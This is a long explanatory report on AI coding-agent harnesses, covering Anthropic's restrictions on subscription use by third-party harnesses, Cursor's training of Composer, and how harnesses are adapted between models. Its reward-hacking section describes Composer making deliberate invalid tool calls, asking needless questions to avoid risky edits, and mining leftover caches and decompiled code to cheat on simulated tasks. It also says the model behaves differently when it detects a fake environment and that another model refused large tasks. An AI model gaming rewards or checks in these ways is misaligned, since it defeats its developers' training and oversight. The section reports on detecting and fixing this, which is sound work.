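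### The Agent SDK

Developers can use Claude Code's harness in their own products through the Claude Agent SDK, a library from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Agent SDK 概览*, the Chinese edition of the SDK's overview, the library gives Python and TypeScript programs the same tools, agent loop and context management as Claude Code. Anthropic's suggested uses include agents that fix faults in live systems and assistants that review contracts. A related command, `claude -p`, runs Claude Code from a script, without a person at the keyboard.

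A software development kit (SDK) is often a set of parts from which the developer builds the loop, and on Macedo's test such a kit isn't yet a harness. The Agent SDK, however, comes with the loop already built, so a legal assistant made with it is a third-party product running largely on the native harness. Its developer still chooses the instructions and can add tools, and a contract review may therefore look very different from the coding work Anthropic designed the loop for.

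Claude Code can also run with models other than Claude. In September 2026, The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* described workarounds that developers use to connect it to cheaper models, including OpenAI's.

### The dispute over subscriptions

The two main ways to pay for Claude are a subscription and an API key. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and usage limits, and the user signs in with a Claude account. Use through an API key is billed by the token. Heavy users get far more for their money from a subscription. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic restores third-party agent access with new usage limits* (2026) reports that people on plans costing $20 to $200 a month ran agents that used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

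By late 2025, several third-party harnesses let users sign in with their Claude subscriptions. One was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies. Signing in gave the harness an OAuth token, a credential used in place of the user's password, and the harness made its requests look as if they came from Claude Code.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting these tokens unless they came from Claude Code, according to aicentral's *Escape Velocity*. Users saw the message "This credential is only authorized for use with Claude Code". Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed the change on X. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes him as saying that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He also admitted that Anthropic's filters had banned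 some accounts by mistake, and said the company was restoring them.

In February, Anthropic put the restriction in writing, saying that using a subscription token in any other product, tool or service broke the rules. aicentral describes this as an amendment to the terms of service, while Engineer's Codex describes it as an update to Claude Code's documentation, where the section on credentials now appears. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing.

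One of the best-known critics, Ruby on Rails creator David Heinemeier Hansson, called the block "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code", according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Garry's List complained that Anthropic gave no warning and that tools "broke overnight", but acknowledged that the harnesses had been spoofing Claude Code's identity. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) later argued that a captive audience lets Anthropic fall behind better harnesses.

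Anthropic's capacity argument is a reasonable case for limiting automated use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that a person might send a few hundred prompts a day, while an autonomous agent can make thousands of requests. But Claude Code can run automatically too, and a person who types requests into OpenCode all afternoon may put no more load on Anthropic's servers than one who types them into Claude Code.

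Anthropic then changed its policy several times. In early April it stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agents such as the open-source OpenClaw. It gave subscribers a one-time credit that, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, they could also spend in third-party products. In May it announced a partial reversal, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* described as having "a big catch". Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, whether through the Agent SDK, `claude -p` or an outside agent. This plan fit the capacity argument better, because it put Anthropic's own automated tools under the same limit as outside agents. Many subscribers disliked it, and some said they were moving to Codex.

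Anthropic paused the credit on 15 June, the day it was due to start. A notice still posted in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps continue to draw on subscription limits. In July, a user signed in to Pi, a third-party coding agent, with a Claude plan. Pi warned that Anthropic would bill the usage per token, outside the plan's limits, according to the user's account in Invidious Musings. This warning seems to contradict the notice. Anthropic may have meant only third-party apps built on the Agent SDK, but the notice doesn't say so.

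OpenAI, by contrast, let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in OpenCode, OpenHands, RooCode and Pi, according to aicentral, even though OpenAI's documentation ties its coding models quite closely to Codex CLI's tools.

### The rules in November 2026

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription sign-in for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". Third-party developers may not offer Claude login in their products, send requests through their users' plans, or store their users' login tokens. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

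A platform may host Claude Code and let customers sign in with their own subscriptions, but it must run the program unmodified and leave every sign-in method available. A developer therefore can't change the harness by editing Claude Code and still use the subscription login.

| Use of Claude | How the user or developer signs in | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Claude Code | Claude plan, API key or cloud provider | Plan limits, or per token |
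| A person's own use of the Agent SDK or `claude -p` | Claude plan, API key or cloud provider | Plan limits, or per token |
| A third-party harness or product | API key or cloud provider | Per token |

Access by API key remained open throughout the dispute. Developers can get a key from Anthropic or reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and use Claude in OpenCode or their own harness. The restriction changes the price of using Claude in other harnesses, but not the model or the text that the harness sends it, so researchers can still compare Claude across harnesses if they pay API prices.

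Two recent changes make this access easier to pay for. Since October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly API credits, though Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says subscribers can't spend them in Claude Code. On 17 November, Anthropic began testing "linked billing", which lets customers pay for their own Claude use in a third-party app without giving it an API key. According to *Claude 关联计费测试上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, customers must set a monthly limit of no more than $50 for apps still in testing. Customers pay for API calls, so linked billing doesn't restore the fixed-price access that OpenCode's users lost in January.

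## Cursor's Composer and the Cursor editor

Cursor trained its own model, Composer, in the harness that its customers use, and has published a detailed account of how it did so. Anthropic, by contrast, hasn't said whether it trained Claude inside Claude Code.

Cursor began as a code editor whose AI features ran mainly on other companies' models. It still offers those models, but it also wanted one of its own. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained why in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He compared a model to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor cares about one task, which he described as software engineering "inside Cursor and inside Cursor only", so it could devote all of the space to that task, without trying to make the model portable, and get a cheaper model.

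### From the first Composer to Composer 2.5

Cursor released the first Composer model on 29 October 2025. According to its announcement, *Composer*, the company wanted a model that could "call any tool in the Cursor Agent harness", so it trained Composer with RL using the same search and editing tools as the product. Training required hundreds of thousands of coding environments running at once. The model's main attraction was speed. It generated text four times as fast as models of similar ability, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored higher on Cursor's own benchmark.

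Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, trained with much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Composer 2 followed on 19 March and Composer 2.5 in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 starts from the same open model as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

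Composer 2.5 is still the current version. SpaceX, which had already merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. On 30 November, the company renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor keeps its agent harness.

Composer's future is less certain. In July, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they trained together. Cursor called it "the first we've built for more than software engineering", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). On the same day, Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Some customers feared that the company would drop Composer. An employee replied in *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a thread on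 Cursor's forum, that Composer 2.5 "remains supported" and that Cursor still plans to release new models of that size.

### Continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training most fully. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

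Cursor also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared the candidates on how well they predicted the code in Cursor's codebase and whether they could work out a file's contents after a long series of edits. A third test measured coding knowledge, using questions Cursor wrote from cases where an earlier Composer had needed to read a library's source code or search the web.

The first stage was continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now mostly in code. Cursor used most of the computing power on passages of 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter time on passages of up to 256,000, and finished with a little fine-tuning on coding tasks. To check whether continued pretraining would make a better agent, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical RL. The better a version predicted code after pretraining,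 the more reward it earned in RL.

Continued pretraining doesn't involve a harness. Cassano said that the model learns about libraries and common code patterns at this stage, and learns to call tools and navigate its environment in the RL that follows. What Composer learned from continued pretraining should therefore be just as useful in a third-party harness. The habits that might not carry over come mostly from RL.

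### Reproducing Cursor for training

In the RL stage, every attempt at a task is a simulated Cursor session. Composer 2 has tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web, and searching the codebase by exact text or by meaning. Some of these tools, such as the search by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so Cursor runs a "shadow deployment", a second copy of its product's backend, for training. The model's codebase searches during training go through the same software as customers' searches.

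Cursor gives each of the model's attempts its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. These machines run on Anyrun, the platform behind Cursor's cloud agents. Anyrun can start more than 500 machines a second in each cluster, and it can copy a machine in the middle of a task so that a long attempt can resume after a failure.

Cursor reproduced even small details of a user's computer. It controls the model's internet access through a proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through. Proxies often rely on settings that any program on the machine can read, but Cursor redirects the traffic at a lower level, without such settings, to make the machine more like a real one.

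One reason for such care is that Composer can sometimes tell when an environment is fake. Cassano said the model then behaves differently, trying tricks that earn a better reward there but won't help a customer.

Cursor's researchers use the term "train-test mismatch" for any difference between the conditions in which a model trains and those in which people use it. They trained Composer in its native harness to keep this mismatch small. Using a third-party harness would bring the mismatch back, but the researchers ran Composer only in Cursor's harness, so they don't report how much that would matter.

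Cursor also deliberately makes some tools check their arguments more strictly in training than in the product, which encourages the model to write precise calls. It removes certain tools in some environments to make the model easier to steer. Composer therefore trained with varying sets of tools, which could make it slightly more adaptable, but all the tools were versions of Cursor's own.

Cassano thought Composer had learned these tools so well that it "would work even without a prompt", though this was an impression, not a test result. If he is right, a developer who moved Composer to another harness would have to use the prompt to override habits that the model has even without one.

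### What Cursor rewards

As in the RL procedure described earlier, Composer makes several attempts at each task, and training favours the better ones. The reward reflects whether the code is correct and concise and follows good engineering practice.

Cursor omits the division by the group's standard deviation from the usual formula for advantages. Suppose four attempts all produce correct code, but two score 1.00 and two score 0.99 because of a small difference in style. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the usual formula gives advantages of about +1 and −1, as large as if two attempts had passed and two had failed. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. This matters for Composer because Cursor adds many small rewards for behaviour that suits its product.

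These include rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for misusing tools, such as adding items to a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. The researchers also watch for new habits during training and sometimes add rewards in response. For example, they noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor wanted Composer to use its other tools as well, though a model that relied only on the terminal might have been easier to move to another harness, since almost every coding harness offers one.

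Another penalty discourages unnecessary work:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

$x$ measures the effort of an attempt, combining the number of turns and tool calls with the tokens used for thinking, calling tools, reading their output and writing the final message. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds about $(1+kx)^{-q}$ to the penalty. If $k$ were 1 and $q$ were 0.5, an extra unit would add about 1 at the start of a job but only about 0.1 after 99 units. The model therefore learns to finish easy requests quickly, where users notice delays, but can keep working on hard ones. It also learned to make several tool calls at once. Since $x$ includes tool output, how much the model reads before acting may partly reflect how much text Cursor's tools return.

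For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct individual mistakes during training. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and gets a "Tool not found" error, but then makes hundreds of valid calls and completes the task, the error hardly changes the final reward. So Cursor goes back to the turn with the error and inserts a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, which makes the model more likely to choose a tool that exists. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint towards those it assigns with the hint, for that turn only.

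Calling a missing tool is a typical mistake for a model in an unfamiliar harness. It's unclear from Cursor's description whether this training taught Composer to check which tools it has, which would help it in any harness, or just to remember Cursor's tools, which could make the problem worse in other harnesses.

### Summaries written by the model

Composer also learned to compact its own context. When its 200,000-token context window fills up, Composer 2.5 writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Cursor calls this self-summarisation and introduced it with Composer 1.5.

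A single training attempt can contain several of these summaries, and all the text in the attempt receives the same final reward. When the model completes the task, training reinforces its summaries along with the work that followed from them. When it fails, for example after omitting the cause of a bug from a summary, training makes that summary less likely. According to Cassano, the model learns to write good summaries at the same time as it learns to follow them, and it keeps working for millions of tokens in training.

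Cursor's research team found that when Composer was trained to summarize its own context, it made fewer errors than with compaction that relied on a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens. The harness normally manages context, and this training gave the model part of that job. A third-party harness that wrote the summaries itself, or asked for them in another form, would lose some of the benefit of the training.

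### Benchmark results and the harnesses behind them

Cursor's main test is CursorBench, a private benchmark made from its engineers' real coding sessions. The requests are short and often vague, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with between 7 and 10 for two versions of SWE-bench.

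In one task, a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The user points the agent to code and logs and asks it to fix the problem. The logs contain unrelated warnings, but the cause is a fault in a build tool, which leaves an old error in memory between attempts.

The table gives pass rates in percent for Composer 2 and some of the models Cursor compared it with. The scores in brackets come from the models' makers, and all but one of the others come from Cursor's runs in its own harness.

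| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) | 36.0 |
| Composer 1 | 40.0 | 56.9 | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 47.9 | 65.9 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0, in Claude Code (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.8 (77.3) | 74.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 | 63.9 |

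The exception is Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done in a terminal. The model's first score comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where it ran in Claude Code.

The most informative comparison is between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, the model it was trained from. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi when both run in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score reported by Moonshot, Kimi's developer. One explanation is that Kimi does worse in Cursor's harness and that much of Composer's training went into making up the difference. But Moonshot's test may have differed in other ways. For instance, Cursor gave the models no instructions about writing or running tests.

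On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 leads Kimi by 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and by 10.9 points against Moonshot's own figure for Kimi, so most of the lead remains whichever Kimi score is used. The lead is largest, at 25.3 points, on CursorBench, where Cursor made the tasks, the harness and the model. That lead could come from better coding, familiarity with the tools or practice with the kinds of requests Cursor's users make, and a single score can't separate these.

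The GPT models' Terminal-Bench scores are also lower in Cursor's harness than in OpenAI's reports, by 12.5 points for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of that gap comes from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked three tasks that Cursor then counted as failures.

Composer 2.5 improved on all three benchmarks. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, lists scores of 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, up from 52.2% for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default setting and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%, though both scored slightly higher than Composer at their highest settings.

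Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), an outside test, also found a large improvement, scoring Composer 2.5 at 62 on its index of coding agents, up from 48 for Composer 2. Opus 4.7 scored 66 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, but they cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, while the standard version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.07. All three models ran in their native harnesses, so the results compare the products but don't show how the models would perform in other harnesses.

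### Training on live users

Even an exact copy of Cursor lacks real users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on its customers' sessions, a method it calls "real-time RL". *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it works.

Cursor releases a version of the model to customers, collects billions of tokens from their sessions, and turns their responses into rewards. The researchers don't list all the signals they use, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. Cassano described the signals more loosely, as signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model had done. Cursor then adjusts the model and runs it through tests, including CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't become noticeably worse. If it passes, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process.

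A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data close to "on-policy", meaning the model in training is the same model that produced the sessions. With older data, Cursor would be correcting the behaviour of a model that had already changed.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

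| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the original rates or the margin of error. If Cursor also used kept edits and messages expressing dissatisfaction as rewards, the test mainly shows that the model got better at what it was trained to do. Even so, real customers' reactions are better evidence of usefulness than another benchmark score.

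Live training can't replace the simulations. A model has to be good before people will use it enough to provide feedback. In simulation, Cursor can also compare many attempts at the same request, while in live training each request produces only one attempt, and a customer has to deal with the result if it goes badly.

This method could tie Composer even more closely to Cursor, because the model learns from how people use that one product. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, which would narrow its training further.

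### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

RL can reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues found two cases in the live training.

In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid call, so these examples never counted as failures. On tasks the model usually failed, training made its ordinary failed attempts less likely but left the attempts with invalid calls alone, so those became a larger share of its attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as negative ones.

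Composer made these broken calls in its native harness, with tools it had been trained on extensively. A tester who saw them might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the format.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is unclear, but the reward function didn't limit how often it asked. Without a correction, the share of responses in which the model edited code would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

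Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who complain when their work isn't done, while a simulation only records a higher score. That may be true of broken tool calls, which are easy to notice. It is less convincing for unneeded questions, since a user can't easily tell a useful question from one the model asks to avoid an edit. Cursor found that problem by looking at the trend across many sessions.

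Composer 2.5 also found ways to cheat in simulated tasks. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a program and asks the model to rewrite it. The model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor discovered these cases with monitoring agents. Unlike the broken tool calls, both tricks would work in any harness with a terminal.

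### Whether Composer can run outside Cursor

Cursor has never offered Composer through a general API. When the first version came out, Willison could find no way to call it directly (*Composer*, 2025). Cursor's product page still says that Composer 2.5 is "only available in Cursor", which covers the desktop app, the website, the command-line tool (Cursor CLI) and the mobile app. Artificial Analysis also found no API that outsiders could use, though Cursor does have an SDK for building agents on the model.

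The one exception came in early June 2026, when xAI announced in *Composer 2.5* that people could select the model in Grok Build. Grok Build was then xAI's own terminal agent, with a separate harness, and SpaceX hadn't yet bought Cursor. After Grok Build's code was published in July, Willison (2026) found in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that it included tools copied from Codex CLI and OpenCode, among them `apply_patch`. He thought that Grok Build could switch between sets of tools but wasn't sure how it selected a set. So Composer may have been using another company's tools there, or tools much closer to those it was trained with.

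For several months, then, a tester could have run the same tasks with Composer 2.5 in both Cursor CLI and Grok Build. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Grok Build* instead compares Composer 2.5 in Cursor CLI, which scored 38 on a newer version of the index, with Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, which scored 64. Because both the model and the harness differed, the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed to the gap.

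There may have been a second way to reach the model, through xAI's API. *feat(models): add grok-composer-2.5-fast to xAI model list*, by a developer called lidge-jun, proposed adding Composer to Hermes Agent, a neutral harness. The developer reported that the API answered requests for the model even though xAI didn't list it. This is one person's report, and xAI could withdraw the undocumented service at any time.

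Since the November merger, Grok Build's terminal tool has run Cursor's harness, so developers no longer have an official way to run Composer in a different one. The older Grok Build code is still public, and developers can use it with models on their own computers, but they can't run Composer this way because Cursor hasn't released its weights.

Outsiders have no supported way to test how well Composer works in other harnesses. They can run Kimi K2.5 in any harness because its weights are open, but that wouldn't show how Cursor's training changed the model. Cursor could test this by running Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 on the same tasks in its own harness and in a neutral one. If Composer's lead over Kimi shrank in the neutral harness, that would suggest part of the lead comes from training for Cursor's harness.

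## How other companies' harnesses adapt to these models

Besides Composer, Cursor's editor runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor can't retrain these models for its harness, so it adapts the harness to them. Cursor (2025) described the changes it made, with OpenAI's help, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5-Codex.

### Cursor's changes for Codex

Codex models learned to search, read and edit mostly through the terminal, because OpenAI gave them few other tools in training. In Cursor, they sometimes struggled with an edit and wrote the file with a short Python script instead of using Cursor's edit tool. Cursor considers the edit tool safer and better for users, so it made the names and definitions of its tools more like the equivalent shell commands, such as `rg` for ripgrep, and told the models to prefer a tool to a shell command whenever a suitable tool exists. The prompt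 in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* contains almost the same instruction.

Some tools needed explicit instructions on when to use them, in addition to a good description. Cursor's `read_lints` returns warnings from a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes. Cursor found that Codex tended not to call it until the prompt included instructions to do so after substantial edits, on the files Codex had just changed.

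Cursor also deleted all the instructions in its prompt about talking to the user during a task, because Codex models of that generation didn't write preambles. It reports that the final code got better, but doesn't say by how much.

Cursor also deleted an instruction not to waste tokens, which Codex sometimes took as a reason to abandon a large task. Cursor says OpenAI trains its models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, so general advice from the harness could outweigh the user's request. The same instruction might do no harm with a model that reads it less literally.

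### Keeping the reasoning between calls

Cursor published a measured effect for only one change, which was keeping the model's reasoning from one call to the next. When Cursor removed that reasoning from GPT-5-Codex, performance on CursorBench fell by 30%, though Cursor doesn't say whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to infer why it took each step, and Cursor says it often loses track of subgoals, calls tools in the wrong order or works out the same thing again. Cursor now has an alert for when its harness fails to pass the reasoning on.

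Cursor contrasts its 30% loss for Codex with a 3% loss for GPT-5 on SWE-bench, and concludes that Codex is especially dependent on its reasoning. The comparison is weak because the models and benchmarks differed. CursorBench tasks tend to need much larger code changes, so a run probably contains more reasoning to lose. The 3% figure also comes from OpenAI, which reported it as the gain from using the Responses API instead of Chat Completions with the same prompt and setup. Still, a 30% loss is serious even if Codex is no more dependent on its reasoning than GPT-5.

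On some recent Claude models, Anthropic's API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the block and continue. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

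Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder to train another model on Claude's output without permission, which is called distillation. Some users had edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude print its encrypted reasoning. But harnesses also edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as to compact them, add reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic offers other ways to do these things, including its own compaction service, and warns that dropping thinking blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. Claude Code's users don't have to change anything, but developers of third-party harnesses may have to rewrite the part that manages the conversation.

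### A prompt and an edit tool for each model

Cursor gives each model the edit format it was trained to use: patches for OpenAI's models and string replacement for Anthropic's. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz say that either model could use either format, but that the unfamiliar one uses extra reasoning tokens and causes more mistakes, though they don't say how many more.

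Cursor also tailors its prompts to different companies' models, and even to different versions of one company's model. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise ones better. When Cursor gets early access to a new model, its engineers start with the version of the harness for the most similar existing model. They then spend weeks running tests to see where the new model gets confused, having colleagues use it, and adjusting the prompts and tools. One model began refusing work as its context window filled up, saying that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced these refusals by changing the prompt.

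The neutral harness OpenCode picks one of eight prompts by looking for certain strings in the model's identifier, according to a public copy of its source code. There is one each for Codex models, other GPT models, older OpenAI models, Gemini, Claude, Kimi and Trinity, and a default for everything else, such as DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's newest models don't have "codex" in their names, so they get the general GPT prompt even though they inherited Codex's coding abilities.

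OpenCode also gives GPT models `apply_patch` instead of the usual `edit` and `write` tools, according to *What is OpenCode?*, a guide to the program's internals. *OpenCode*, a profile of the source code, quotes the code that offers `apply_patch` when a setting called `usePatch` is on and the other two tools when it is off.

Warp, which makes a terminal program with its own coding agent, didn't offer Codex models at first because they worked badly in its harness. Warp reports that the early ones planned less well than the general GPT models it had tested, often failed to use its file-search tools, and completed tasks less consistently. It added GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after it adopted `apply_patch`, renamed its `grep` tool `ripgrep`, and stopped asking the models for preambles, because those requests had made them stall or loop.

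After Warp changed its harness, the Codex models did 3–5% better than the equivalent GPT models in Warp's own tests. Warp doesn't report how the new Codex models did before the change, and it says they were much more robust in unfamiliar harnesses than the early ones, so the improvement could be due as much to OpenAI's training as to Warp's changes.

Cursor and Warp kept most of their tools and made them more familiar to the models, but Brian Fioca of OpenAI recommends removing almost all of a harness's tools. In Roo Code's *GPT-5 Codex Works Best When You Strip Your Harness Down* (2025), he says that GPT-5-Codex works better with just `apply_patch` and ripgrep. Roo Code adds that GPT-5 handles varied tools better because OpenAI trained it to generalise across harnesses.

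No pass rates are available for either approach, so it's unclear which works better. Removing tools is quick, but the model loses whatever the harness offers beyond a terminal. If Cursor had done this, it would have had to give up `read_lints`, which Codex used after it got clear instructions.

### Translating between APIs

OpenCode can connect directly to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Code and Codex CLI each send requests in their own maker's format, so a user who wants to run another company's model in them needs a translation layer, a program that converts the requests and replies.

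LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* explains how to run other companies' models in Claude Code through LiteLLM's proxy. The user replaces the address Claude Code sends requests to with the proxy's address. If the model is GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, the proxy converts each request from Anthropic's format to OpenAI's and sends it to the model. It then converts the reply to Anthropic's format, and Claude Code runs any tool calls as if Claude had made them. Anthropic lets organisations put such proxies between Claude Code and its models, but doesn't support using them to reach models other than Claude.

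Translation can also let a harness run a rival company's model. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials to test how reliably agents use skills. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol will each run in four harnesses. Six of the eight combinations connect directly, while Claude in Codex and GPT in Claude Code go through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models.

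A translation layer like this only lets the model and harness communicate. GPT-6.1 Sol still receives Claude Code's system prompt and string-replacement editor, so any of the model's formatting or procedural habits that don't fit Claude Code remain a problem.

The connection can also lose information. Losing reasoning is the most serious case, given Cursor's result. According to Anthropic, if an API rejects the signature on one of Claude's thinking blocks, Claude Code retries without the earlier thinking and leaves it out of every later request. The run continues, so the user may not notice that the model has lost its earlier reasoning.

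A translation layer built on the older Chat Completions interface can lose the model's reasoning as well as the `phase` labels, because, according to OpenAI, models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra can call tools through that interface only with reasoning switched off.

Caching can also be less effective. An API can save time and money by reusing its processing of an earlier prompt if the new prompt starts with the same text. In OpenAI's tests, cache use was 40% to 80% better with the Responses API than with Chat Completions. Claude Code identifies itself in a short block at the start of its system prompt. Anthropic's API removes the block, but other providers receive it as part of the prompt. In older versions of Claude Code, the block changed with every request, so Anthropic warned that these providers could reuse less of their earlier processing.

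A harness may also assume the wrong context window for a model. Claude Code assumes 200,000 tokens for any model it doesn't recognise. If the real limit is 128,000, Claude Code keeps adding to the conversation until the provider rejects it. LiteLLM notes that entering the correct limit in its proxy doesn't help, because Claude Code controls when the conversation is compacted. The user has to change the setting in Claude Code.

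Other features can turn off without an error. Claude Code requests some of them with a header and a matching field in the request body. If a gateway removes both, the feature turns off, but if it removes only the header, the request fails. Anthropic also warns against rewording error messages at the gateway, because Claude Code uses the wording to determine how to retry.

A model's name can also lead a harness to use the wrong prompt. Claude Code lists a gateway's models only if their names contain "claude" or "anthropic", so LiteLLM suggests names like `kimi-k3-claude-compatible`. OpenCode checks for "claude" before "kimi", so if it used that name, it would give Kimi the prompt written for Claude.

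### Porting a generic harness to a Codex model

Suppose a developer wants to add GPT-5.3-Codex to a harness that already works with several companies' models. The harness has a string-replacement editor, calls models through Chat Completions and asks them to announce each step. The table lists changes to the harness, based on OpenAI's migration advice and what Cursor and Warp learned, and the kind of dependence each one addresses.

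| Generic harness | Change for GPT-5.3-Codex | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Chat Completions | Use the Responses API | Runtime state |
| Saves only text and tool calls | Return every output item, including reasoning and `phase` labels | Runtime state |
| Trims or rewrites old messages | Leave them unchanged, and use OpenAI's compaction when the context fills up | Runtime state |
| `edit_file`, with old and new text | Offer `apply_patch` | Format |
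| `search_code` and `execute` | Offer a search tool modelled on `rg`, and OpenAI's shell tool | Format |
| "Explain your plan before each step" | Delete | Procedure |
| "Use as few tokens as possible" | Delete | Procedure |
| A linter tool with only a description | Add an instruction saying when to call it | Procedure |
| A general prompt for all models | Start from OpenAI's prompt, especially its sections on persistence, exploring code and using tools | Procedure |

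It makes sense for developers to start with runtime state. A model that keeps losing its reasoning will do badly with any prompt, so they could otherwise spend days rewriting instructions that were fine.

Adapting the editor takes the most work. Suppose the user wants to rename `billing.py` to `invoices.py` and update every file that imports it. With the old editor, the model would rename the file in the terminal and then make a separate replacement for each import. A single patch can do all of this, because the patch format can create, delete and move files as well as edit them. Warp had to change both its agent and its client program to support the format, and found that edits became more reliable, particularly in large refactors across several files.

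Warp found that Codex CLI's own parser mishandled patches with more than one context marker, the `@@` line that shows where a change belongs. Developers who copy Codex CLI's code should therefore test the parser separately, so that they don't mistake its failures for the model's.

OpenAI advises developers to remove requests for status updates, but says later in the same guide that they can prompt GPT-5.3-Codex for these updates. The advice therefore also needs testing. The safest course is to delete the requests, then restore the useful ones and check whether more runs end early.

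After each change, the developer should run the same tasks again and read the trajectories as well as the pass rate. Rejected tool calls suggest a problem with format. If the model keeps repeating its investigations, the harness may be losing the model's reasoning. For tests with no user to answer questions, OpenAI suggests telling the model to work more autonomously.

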